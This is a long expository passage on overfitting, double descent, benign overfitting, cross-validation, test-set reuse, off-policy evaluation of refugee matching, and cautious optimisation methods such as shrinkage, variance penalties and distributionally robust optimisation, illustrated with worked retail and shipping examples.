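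Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the labels are pure noise, also with variance 1. The best coefficients are all zero, with an expected loss of 1. With *n* = 1,000 records and *d* inputs, the excess loss averages *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *d* is below 999 and *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) when *d* is above 1,001.

| Inputs | Average empirical loss | Average excess loss |
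|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

When there are about as many inputs as records, fitting the noise takes huge coefficients. Adding more inputs gives ERM more exact fits to choose from, and the shortest coefficient vector that fits exactly gets shorter, so the excess loss falls again. If there is something to learn, the expected loss often also falls at the start, as the first useful inputs are added. This pattern of two falls separated by a peak is called **double descent**.

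With pure noise, using no inputs would be best, so this table gives no reason to prefer the larger models. Larger models are sometimes better for linear problems with a real signal. *Fit without fear* (2021) reports that early studies found cases in which a model with more parameters than records did better than any smaller one.

### When overfitting is benign

Benign overfitting needs a few strong inputs to carry the signal and many weak ones to absorb the noise. Adding inputs alone is not enough, because choosing the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data also shrinks the signal. If the signal is spread evenly over 100,000 inputs with equal variance, a fit to 1,000 records recovers only about 1% of it.

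Suppose there are 10 strong inputs with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.001. Only the strong inputs affect the label, their squared coefficients add up to 1, and the noise has variance 1. Because there are so many weak inputs, they can fit any remaining errors on the 1,000 records with small coefficients. The squared length of those coefficients is about the sum of the squared errors divided by 100, the total variance of the weak inputs. The strong coefficients therefore come out almost as if ERM had minimised

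sum of squared errors + 100 × squared length of the strong coefficients.

This is regularised ERM without an explicit penalty. It shrinks the strong coefficients by about 9%, which adds 0.008 to the expected loss. Noise in the strong coefficients adds another 0.008, and the weak coefficients add 0.010. The model has an empirical loss of 0 and an expected loss of about 1.03, so the generalisation gap is about 1.03, but the excess loss is only about 0.03.

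This works because the total variance of the weak inputs (100) is well below *n*, so the signal doesn't shrink much. There are also far more weak inputs (100,000) than *n*, so the noise spreads thinly across them.

When the weak inputs have unequal variances, Bartlett and colleagues replace their number with an effective number:

R = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

If a few variances dominate, R is much smaller than the actual number of inputs. The weak inputs are those left after setting aside the highest-variance inputs, one at a time, until the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times *n* times the largest of them. If this takes *k* inputs, with *k* well below *n*, the noise contributes about k/n + n/R times its variance to the excess loss. There are proven upper and lower bounds of this form that match apart from constants.

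Few problems with infinitely many inputs meet these conditions. If the variance of the *i*-th input is proportional to 1/(i^α (ln(i + 1))^β) and stays fixed as *n* grows, overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Many more problems meet the conditions when the number of inputs is finite but grows faster than *n*. Adding a small, equal amount of noise to every input can then make overfitting benign, even if the original variances fall off quickly.

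### Other ways of choosing an exact fit

Not all training methods lead to the shortest coefficient vector. In some settings, Adam, a common method for training neural networks, instead minimises the largest absolute coefficient. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies exact fits that minimise the ℓp norm, the *p*th root of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to the power *p*. This norm is ordinary length when *p* = 2 and the largest absolute coefficient when *p* is infinite.

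They prove that overfitting can be benign for every *p* above 1 without assuming that inputs are normally distributed, though they do assume that inputs are independent and rarely take extreme values. The conditions depend strongly on *p*. With 1,000 records and 100,000 weak inputs, each weak input's variance must be well below 0.01 for ordinary length (*p* = 2). For the largest coefficient (*p* = ∞), their guarantee requires it to be well below 0.0000001. As *p* approaches 1, the guarantee requires many more weak inputs, over 10¹⁶ at *p* = 1.1.

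At *p* = 1, where the fit minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, benign overfitting can fail completely. Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which each input is plus or minus a fixed amount and the excess loss grows at least like ln *n* with constant probability. Earlier work had shown that overfitting can be benign for this norm when the inputs are normally distributed, so the variances alone don't determine whether overfitting is benign. Even with normal inputs, the excess loss can fall very slowly. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) cites a proof by Chatterji and Long that it can fall exponentially more slowly for *p* = 1 than for *p* = 2, even when only a few inputs matter.

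*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting for all finite powers q above 1. These conditions use a generalised effective number of weak inputs, which matches R up to a constant when the norm is ordinary length (q = 2).

All these conditions concern the true distribution of the inputs, which the decision-maker doesn't know. A bound on the expected loss calculated from the fitted model itself would be more useful. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that a broad class of such bounds works poorly for the shortest exact fit. Any bound in the class that is valid for a wide enough range of distributions is too high by a constant for some quite ordinary distribution.

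## How can the true cost be measured before the decision is used?

The retailer with five days of records chose an order of 60, which would have cost 34 a day on those five days, but its expected cost was 42. To discover this in advance, the retailer needs demand records that it did not use to choose the order. Data kept back for this purpose are called held-out data, or a test set.

The order doesn't depend on the held-out days, so its average cost over *m* of those days is an unbiased estimate of its true cost, with a standard error of σ/√m, regardless of how many candidates there were.

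Held-out data is therefore very useful for flexible models. For the SVM with 4,000 inputs, the VC formula gave a useless margin of 5.6, but a thousand new records would estimate its true error rate of 6.4% with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

### What holding data back costs

Records that the retailer holds back can't improve the order. With 100 days of records and evenly spread demand, the two ways of using them compare as follows:

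| Use of the 100 days | Expected cost of the order | Average estimate of that cost | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and estimate on all 100 | 37.89 | 37.13 | 2.2 |
| Choose on 80, estimate on the other 20 | 37.99 | 37.99 | 4.8 |

Holding back 20 days makes the order only 0.10 a day worse. It removes a bias of 0.76 from the cost estimate but more than doubles the random error, so this retailer would get a better estimate by measuring the cost on the same full sample used to choose the order. Holding data back gives a better estimate when the generalisation gap is large compared with the standard error, as it is for the SVM.

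### Sharing the data

Cross-validation uses every record both to choose a decision and to measure loss, though never at the same time. In K-fold cross-validation, we divide the records into K equal parts, choose a decision using all but one part, and measure its loss on the part left out. We repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the K losses. With one record per part, the method is called leave-one-out.

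The retailer's five demands were 15, 30, 40, 60 and 85. If the day with demand 15 is left out, SAA orders 60, which would cost 45 on that day. Leaving out each of the other days in turn gives costs of 30, 20, 60 and 135. The leave-one-out estimate is the average of the five costs, 58. On this sample, it is further from the true cost of 42 than the empirical loss of 34 is. Over all samples of five days, though, the leave-one-out estimate averages 50, which is closer to the average true cost of 45.2 than the average empirical loss of 30 is.

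The average of 50 is too high because it is the expected cost of an order based on four days rather than five. Iyengar and colleagues give a formula for this bias. If the excess loss is about B/n, K-fold cross-validation overstates the expected cost by about B/((K − 1)n). For the retailer with 100 days, B is 37.5, so the overstatement is 0.09 with five folds, 0.04 with ten and 0.004 with leave-one-out.

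Another option is to split the records at random many times and average the results. The bootstrap is similar, except that it draws *n* records with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time. Averaging reduces the variation caused by the choice of split, but the result still depends on which records were collected, since a thousand splits of 100 days all use the same 100 days. Different splits also share records, so their results are not independent, which makes it hard to say how precise the average is. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that there is no unbiased estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation.

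### Correcting the estimate without holding data back

Leave-one-out cross-validation on 10,000 records requires solving 10,000 optimisation problems. The Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC), developed by Iyengar and colleagues, gives nearly the same estimate after solving only one. It estimates the average generalisation gap and adds it to the empirical loss. The average error that remains shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records.

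The idea is to work out how much each record lowers its own estimated loss by taking part in the choice. The influence function I(z) measures how far the decision moves, per unit of weight, when we give record *z* slightly more weight. Each record has a weight of 1/n, so it moves the decision by about I(z)/n. If g(z) is the slope of that record's loss at the best decision, this move changes the record's loss by g(z)·I(z)/n. Averaging over records gives

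average gap ≈ −(1/n) E[g(Z)·I(Z)].

For ERM without constraints, I(z) is −H⁻¹g(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. With a single parameter, the gap is the variance of the slope divided by the product of *n* and the curvature. The retailer's slope has variance 3 and the curvature is 0.04, so the gap is about 75/*n*. That gives 0.75 for 100 days (the exact figure is 0.76) and 15 for five days (the exact figure is 15.2).

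But the retailer doesn't know the curvature, because it depends on the density of demand near the best order. Iyengar and colleagues estimate that density from the records, which is reasonable with 100 days of data, but five days are far too few.

The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to choose between models, is a special case. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data, and one of the candidate models is true, the correction is the number of parameters divided by *n*.

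OIC needs an explicit loss and decision rule, and it relies on several assumptions:

- The expected loss has second derivatives, and H is invertible. This allows for the kink in the retailer's cost but rules out linear objectives unless we smooth them first.
- The solver gets very close to the minimum, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n.
- Small changes in the data don't change which constraints are binding.
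- There are few enough parameters to estimate H well, which excludes most large neural networks.

OIC removes bias but not random error. For the retailer with 100 days of data, it corrects a bias of 0.75 in an estimate with a standard error of 2.2. The correction matters more when we compare methods, because a more flexible method has a larger bias. In one experiment, Iyengar and colleagues chose how tightly to constrain a portfolio of five assets, using 100 records. Loosening a constraint can only lower the minimum empirical loss, so choosing by that loss is unreliable, and it found the best constraint in only 6% of 200 trials. Choosing by OIC found it in 65%. Ten-fold cross-validation found it in 63%, with about ten times as much computation.

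For some classifiers, the training records can also provide an upper limit on the error rate. An SVM depends only on the records at or inside its margin, so we could discard the rest and get the same rule. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) count the records needed to rebuild a rule, plus any others that it gets wrong. They prove that, for a broad class of methods, the error rate is at most this count divided by *n*, plus a term of order 1/√n. In the simulation with 4,000 inputs, about 2,400 of the 10,000 records lay on the SVM's margin, so the limit is at least 24% for a classifier with an error rate of 6.4%. This limit is valid and much better than 5.6, but a small test set would be more informative.

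### Choosing by the held-out score

Suppose we test 20 classifiers on the same 1,000 held-out records. Each has a true error rate of 10%, so each measured error rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured error rate averages about 8.2%. It is below the true 10% because we used the held-out records to choose the classifier, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also uses an example of 20 classifiers to warn that at least one may have a misleading score.

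The remedy is a second held-out set. Practitioners usually choose between models on a validation set and then score only the chosen model on a test set. The textbook recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark competitions and using the old one as a validation set after each round.

If we fix *k* models in advance and score them on *n* test examples, the union bound limits the largest error in their scores to about √(ln k/n). But researchers usually look at a score, change the model and try again, so later models depend on the test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the guarantee in this case as exponentially worse in *k*.

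An attack by Blum and Hardt (2015) shows why. In it, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set gets about 51.6% right. The contestant then reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. The vote gets about 60% right on this test because it combines the small amount of information that each score gave about the answers, but it gets only 50% right on new questions.

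*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to reuse a test set safely. It is based on differential privacy, which limits what an answer can reveal about any one record. Such methods add random noise to the scores. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), they allow quadratically more queries in the worst case.

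### Reused test sets in practice

Public benchmarks have shown much less overfitting than this attack would suggest. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 50,000 test images, and researchers have probably tested models on them thousands of times. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. But models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, not because researchers had overfitted to the old ones. A review of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle also found little serious overfitting.

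Reusing a test set may cause less overfitting than expected for several reasons. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors in their scores are correlated and selecting the model with the best score introduces less bias. Having more classes may also help. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Blum and Hardt also suggested that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the previous record. If a leaderboard reveals nothing else, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

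The third explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report several scores, as many language-model benchmarks do. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider users who can weight the criteria as they like, so that many different models can hold a record. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows like ln *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is around ln *k*, the required size grows like √*k*. For a million submissions, ln *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000.

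Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combining the rules by majority vote. In 95% of trials, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This fell to 49% when the benchmark reported only a single overall score, and only when a submission set a new record. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the scores, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

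Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured a more ordinary kind of misuse, using the test set to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training). For each of 40 model-benchmark pairs, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best on either a validation set or the test set. They repeated this on 30 random splits of the data, training 36,000 models in all.

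Tuning on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. The score rose in all 40 cases, but the size of the increase is more informative, because choosing the highest of the 30 test scores can't lower the result. In 35 cases, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

When every model was tuned on the test set, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the rankings across the five benchmarks, and both pairs were too close to rank reliably. But when only one model was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Tuning on the test set therefore distorts rankings most when only some competitors do it. The tuning used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, so these results are weak evidence about researchers who repeatedly adjust a model in response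 to its test score.

### When nobody observed the alternative

The retailer can calculate what any order would have cost on any past day, because the demand is on record. A resettlement agency that sent a refugee to one city never learns whether that person would have found work in another city, and holding back records for testing doesn't supply that missing outcome.

The usual method is **model-based evaluation**. Researchers train a model to predict the outcome of each option for each person, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and report the predicted improvement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, reviewed ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the gain. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated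 the decision with exactly the same model used to choose it.

Many of the papers gave no justification. The most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately, and 19 papers cited the stability of their results. Others tested the model or the decision on separate data. Bastani and colleagues show with two examples that none of these justifications is enough, even if the historical decisions were random.

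The first example can be thought of as a drug trial. The benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Researchers give an unlimited number of patients random doses between 0 and 1 and fit a straight line through the origin. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1, so the researchers choose that dose and the patients get no benefit. Training a second model on separate patients gives the same line, so it doesn't reveal the error.

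The model in the second example has the right form, but a penalty on large coefficients distorts it. A person's outcome is *b* times some trait *x* in both city A and city B, so moving people achieves nothing. Nearly everyone in the records went to B, so the records can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and the penalty makes the model split the effect equally between the two. It predicts *bx* in B but only *bx*/2 in A. For a person with *x* = −1, A looks better by *b*/2, and the policy sends them there for no real gain. If *x* is normally distributed with variance 1, the imaginary gain averages 0.2*b* per person.

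Sample splitting doesn't remove these errors, because it only removes errors that differ from one sample to the next, and these are the same in every sample. Accuracy on past data doesn't rule them out either, because they concern options that were rare in the past but that the new policy chooses often. Enough data would fix the problem in the second example but not in the first.

### Sixty per cent gains from nothing

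To see whether this happens in a realistic problem, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee matching in the United States. They based the simulation on a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, which proposed assigning refugees to cities by predicted employment. A simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. Every location had a fixed number of places, all full. Swapping two refugees therefore changed their individual chances of finding work but not the expected number employed, so no assignment could be expected to beat a random one.

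One simulation study trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, randomly assigned to 43 locations, and then optimised the assignment of 1,000 new ones. Over 250 runs, the method from the 2018 study, which uses boosted decision trees, estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

Penalised logistic regression and random forests gave smaller false gains than the boosted trees, but Bastani and colleagues warn that this order changed under other settings. Evaluating the assignment with models trained on bootstrap samples reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and it didn't help at all for the logistic regression.

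### Inverse probability weighting

If past assignments were random, inverse probability weighting (IPW) can evaluate a new policy without predicting outcomes. Some refugees will, by chance, have gone to the place the new policy would choose for them, so their outcomes under that choice were observed. IPW uses only these people and weights each by one over the probability of that assignment. Someone with a 1 in 43 chance of being sent to the chosen city counts 43 times, to stand in for the 42 similar people who went elsewhere. The estimate is unbiased if these probabilities are known and none is zero, and if the policy was chosen without using the test data.

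Matching makes the effective sample much smaller. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 test refugees will have been sent to the location recommended for them. If a third of them find work, the standard error of the estimated employment rate is about 10 percentage points, so even a gain of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from luck. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 24,000 test refugees.

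Augmented IPW (AIPW) can reduce this variance. It starts from the model's predictions for everyone, then uses the matched people to estimate how wrong those predictions are:

estimate = average of [predicted outcome + (actual − predicted outcome)/probability],

where the second term counts only for people who match. A bad model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, such as the 30,000 or so records in refugee matching. That is enough to train a model that passes the usual checks, but too little for IPW to provide convincing evidence against it.

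### The response from the refugee researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the refugee studies before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluating the real American data with IPW and two versions of AIPW. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points. The refugees' employment rate was 33.7% in the original data and 34.2% in the newer data.

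| Method | Original data and models | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW (95% interval) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW (95% interval) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

They repeated the analysis with other choices, such as merging small locations and estimating the assignment probabilities. Across all ten versions, the estimates from IPW and AIPW ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. All 30 estimates were positive, but six of their 95% intervals clearly included zero.

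Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models may have understated the gains, because boosted trees and the Bayesian models they used later both pull extreme predictions towards the average. That is possible, but a similar pull produced the false gain in the example with two cities, so it doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate.

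The new estimates are good evidence that matching helps, though the 30 positive results are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be, because they reuse much of the same data. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the original figure was right. A true gain of 5 points would fit both intervals for the original data, and the model-based figure of 13.2 would then be more than double the true gain. On this evidence, an agency could reasonably try the matching, but it shouldn't promise a gain of 13 points.

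## Can another method choose better from the same data?

Held-out data can show that the decision ERM chose performs worse than it seemed to, but this check does not change the decision. Other methods correct the estimates before choosing. They can choose better only if they correct some candidates' estimates more than others, since adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the choice unchanged.

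Many guarantees for cautious methods ensure only that the true cost is unlikely to exceed the estimate. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, points out that a method can meet such a guarantee without choosing a better decision than ERM.

### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true costs of the options are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ², and each estimate V has an independent normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the average true cost of an option with estimate V is

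m + α(V − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This moves every estimate towards *m*, and moves noisy estimates furthest. It also removes the disappointment, because the estimates determine which option we choose, and that option's shrunken estimate is by definition its average true cost given those estimates.

For example, suppose the true costs of ten suppliers vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 5, so α is ½. The lowest raw estimate averages 89.1, but that supplier's true cost averages 94.6. Shrinkage halves each estimate's distance from 100, so the buyer now expects to pay 94.6 on average. However, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the suppliers, so the buyer chooses the same one and pays the same price.

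Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. If one supplier's estimate is 90 with a standard error of 10, shrinkage moves it to 98. If another's is 94 with a standard error of 2, shrinkage moves it only to 94.8. ERM would choose the first supplier, but the second is cheaper on average.

The buyer rarely knows *m* and τ. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian model to infer them from all the estimates. A buyer who instead assumes the wrong values can still be disappointed. With α = ½, for example, a buyer who believes that suppliers average 100 when they average 105 will underestimate the price by 2.5 on average.

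In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply shrinkage to randomised experiments that companies use to choose between versions of a product. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when someone has selected the winner. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to reduce this sensitivity.

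### Penalising variance

Sample variance penalisation, which Maurer and Pontil proposed, chooses the decision with the lowest value of

Lₙ(*x*) + √( 2a Vₙ(*x*) / n ),

where Vₙ(*x*) is the variance of the decision's losses on the sample and *a* sets the amount of caution. A value of *a* = 3 corresponds to an error rate of about 5%, since e⁻³ is 0.05. The penalty comes from their empirical Bernstein bound. That bound also has a term that depends on the range of the losses, but this term is the same for all candidates with the same range, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

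Maurer and Pontil illustrate the method with two decisions. The first always has a loss of ½. The second has a loss of 0 or 1, with an average slightly above ½, so the first is better. If the second decision's loss averages 0.512, ERM chooses it in about 21% of samples of 1,000 records. With *a* = 3, the method adds a penalty of about 0.039 to the second decision and chooses it in less than 0.1% of samples.

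If the difference between the two averages shrinks like 1/√n, ERM's average excess loss is again of order 1/√n. If *a* grows like ln *n*, the penalised method chooses the variable loss with probability at most of order 1/n, so its excess loss is also at most of order 1/n.

The penalty does well in this example because the better decision has no variance. If the decision with the variable loss has an average loss of 0.488 instead, it becomes the better choice. ERM then chooses it about 77% of the time, and the penalised method only about 5% of the time. The average excess loss is 0.003 for ERM and 0.011 for the penalised method.

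The penalty happens to help the retailer with five days of records. On those days, ordering 60 has a lower average cost than ordering 75, but its standard deviation is higher, at 25 rather than 15. With *a* = 3, the penalty raises the order from 60 to about 72. This reduces the expected cost from 42 to 37.7, close to the minimum of 37.5.

With evenly spread demand, the order with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest variance, so the penalty moves the order in the right direction. This is a coincidence that requires the average cost of leftovers on days with leftovers to equal the average cost of missed sales on days with missed sales. If demand were exponentially distributed and the unit costs were the same, the average for missed sales would be higher, and the penalty would tend to push the order too high.

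### The worst distribution near the sample

**Distributionally robust optimisation** (DRO) evaluates each decision under the least favourable distribution within some distance of the sample, then chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case cost. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If outcome *i* makes up a share p̂ᵢ of the sample and has probability qᵢ under another distribution Q, the divergence is

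KL(p̂, Q) = Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ/qᵢ),

and the estimated cost of *x* is the highest expected loss under any Q with KL(p̂, Q) ≤ r. Setting *r* to 0 gives the ordinary empirical loss.

Van Parys and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, the KL estimate is the least cautious one that meets a chosen error rate. They compare it with all estimates that depend continuously on the outcomes' shares in the sample. They require the probability that the true cost exceeds the estimate to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. The KL estimate meets this requirement, and any other estimate that meets it is at least as high for every possible sample. The same holds for the estimated cost of the chosen decision.

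The proof relies on Sanov's theorem from large-deviations theory. Roughly, the theorem is that when the true distribution is Q, the probability of a sample resembling p̂ is about e^(−n KL(p̂, Q)).

1. The true cost can exceed the KL estimate only if the true distribution is more than *r* away from the sample. The probability of such a sample falls at least as fast as e^(−rn).
2. Suppose another method gives a lower estimate for some sample. Then some distribution less than *r* away has a true cost above that estimate.
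3. If that distribution is the true one, similar samples occur with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn), and the other method's estimate is too low for them. It therefore fails the requirement.

For small *r*, and if every possible outcome has appeared in the sample, the KL estimate is approximately

Lₙ(*x*) + √( 2r Vₙ(*x*) ).

With r = a/n, this is the variance penalty. The two methods can differ substantially when a possible outcome is missing from the sample.

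The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. Many earlier versions of DRO used KL(Q, p̂) instead. This is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome missing from the sample, so those versions consider only distributions over outcomes already seen.

### A sure cost or a rare loss

Suppose the shipper choosing between the courier at 1 and uninsured shipping has a record of 500 shipments without a loss. The sample variance is then zero, so the variance penalty adds nothing and the shipper chooses uninsured shipping, as under ERM.

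The KL method can do better if the shipper includes a loss of 1,000 as a possible outcome. With no losses on record, the divergence is ln(1/q), where *q* is the probability of no loss under the alternative distribution. The method therefore allows any loss probability up to 1 − e^(−r). A 5% error rate corresponds to r = ln(20)/500, or about 0.006. The estimated cost is then about 6, the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit, and the shipper chooses the courier. If a loss of 10,000 were possible, the estimate would be about 60.

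The 5% limit holds at every sample size here, because Chernoff's inequality applies directly to a loss with only two values. The general guarantee from Van Parys and colleagues is much looser. It bounds the error probability by (n + 1)^d e^(−rn), where *d* is the number of possible outcomes. With 500 shipments and two outcomes, reducing that bound to 5% would require an *r* of 0.031, which would give an estimated cost of about 30.

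The KL method would also choose the courier if the true probability of a loss were only 0.0005, although going uninsured would then be the better choice, costing 0.5 on average. Even with no losses in the data, the method's estimate of the cost of going uninsured stays above 1 until *n* is about 3,000. At that point the chance of having seen no losses is only 22%, and a single loss raises the estimate above 1 again.

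The table gives each method's chance of choosing the more expensive option. The variance penalty uses *a* = 3, and the KL method uses a 5% error rate.

| True chance of a loss | Shipments | ERM | Variance penalty | KL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (courier is better) | 500 | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| | 3,000 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| | 20,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.0005 (uninsured is better) | 500 | 22% | 22% | 100% |
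| | 3,000 | 19% | 78% | 78% |
| | 20,000 | 0.3% | 30% | 42% |

With 500 shipments, the KL method reduces the average excess cost by 0.37 per shipment if the chance of a loss is 0.002, but increases it by 0.39 if the chance is 0.0005. The method reliably avoids underestimating costs, but whether it chooses better than ERM depends on the chance of a loss, which the shipper doesn't know.

A record of 500 shipments without a loss can't show which case the shipper is in, because such a record has a 37% chance in one case and a 78% chance in the other. Experience with similar carriers might help. A Bayesian shipper whose experience is equivalent to 500 shipments with two losses would add it to the record, giving two losses in 1,000 shipments and an estimated cost of 2. Experience equivalent to 2,000 shipments with one loss would give an estimate of 0.4, and the shipper would go uninsured.

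### How much caution to ask for

The proof that the KL estimate is the least cautious applies when *r* stays fixed as the sample grows, which makes the error rate fall exponentially. But if *r* stays at 0.006 and the true chance of a loss is 0.0005, the estimated cost of going uninsured approaches about 7.8 instead of the true cost of 0.5, so the shipper will almost always choose the courier however much data there is. If the error rate is fixed at 5% instead, *r* shrinks like 1/n and the estimate approaches the true cost, but the proof no longer applies.

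Bennouna and Van Parys work out the best estimate for different requirements, again for finitely many outcomes and large samples:

| How fast the error rate must fall | Least cautious estimate | Approaches the true cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponentially | Highest expected loss under any distribution | No |
| Exponentially | KL worst case with fixed *r* | No |
| More slowly, but still to zero | Variance penalty with slowly growing *a* | Yes |

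The variance penalty is the best choice in the third row, yet it fails after 500 spotless shipments. These results are consistent because the penalty's optimality holds in the limit where every possible outcome has appeared many times.

None of the three rows covers an error rate that stays at 5%. Bennouna and Van Parys report that other researchers have found the radius at which a related DRO method's error rate converges exactly to a chosen level.

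Liu and colleagues show that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the KL method can fail to keep the estimated costs of all decisions above their true costs at the required error rate. They fix this by combining the KL divergence with a distance that also counts outcomes close to the recorded ones. For finitely many outcomes, they prove that the original KL estimate is the least cautious one that meets the guarantee, even when the guarantee has to cover every decision at once.

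One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Used alone, it can make the cost estimate safer without changing the decision. Lam gives the worst-case cost within a distance λ as the empirical loss plus λ times the steepest slope of the loss, provided the loss is convex in the outcome and the outcome can be any real number. For the retailer, the steepest slope is 3 whatever the order size, because a missed sale costs 3. The method therefore adds 3λ to the estimated cost of every order size, and the retailer still orders 60.

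### Lam's theorem

With enough data, none of these corrections improves much on ERM in a smooth problem. Lam considers methods with a setting λ, such as the weight of a penalty or the size of the region around the sample, that reduce to ERM when λ is 0. The number of parameters is fixed, and λ shrinks to 0 as the sample grows. For a decision with one parameter, the method chooses approximately

x₀ + Y/√n + λK,

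where x₀ is the best decision, *Y* is a normal random error with mean 0 and variance s², and *K* measures how strongly the correction moves the decision. The random error is the same as for ERM. If the expected loss has curvature H at its minimum, the average excess loss is approximately

½H ( s²/n + λ²K² ).

The correction adds a term that can't be negative. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, this term is too small to matter next to s²/n. If λ shrinks more slowly, the term dominates and the method does worse than ERM. If λ shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, the correction adds a bias of the same order as the random error.

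The theorem also holds if we penalise the excess loss with any increasing convex function, such as its square, so that large mistakes count for more. ERM's average penalty is still at least as low as the other method's, apart from terms that vanish in comparison as *n* grows. Lam shows that this is true when the other method adds a standard penalty on the size of a decision, uses DRO with KL or Wasserstein distances, or is one of several Bayesian methods.

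For the retailer with evenly spread demand, the order with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest variance, so *K* is 0 for the variance penalty. Lam's theorem requires *K* not to be 0, so the comparison is inconclusive here.

A method that uses extra knowledge about the distribution can also beat ERM. If the retailer knows that demand is exponentially distributed, estimating the mean and calculating the order from it is more precise than ERM, which picks the order from the sorted past demands. When a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit, this reduces the average excess cost in large samples by about 36%. Lam's version of the theorem for this case shows that further corrections to the calculated order don't help to first order.

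### What the theorem leaves open

A method can still do better than ERM by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n. In the earlier problem of guessing a number with mean μ and variance 1, ERM's guess is the sample average. Multiplying that average by μ²/(μ² + 1/n) moves the guess towards zero and gives the lowest average excess loss of any such multiple. With 100 records, the results are:

| True mean | ERM | Best shrinkage |
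|---|---|---|
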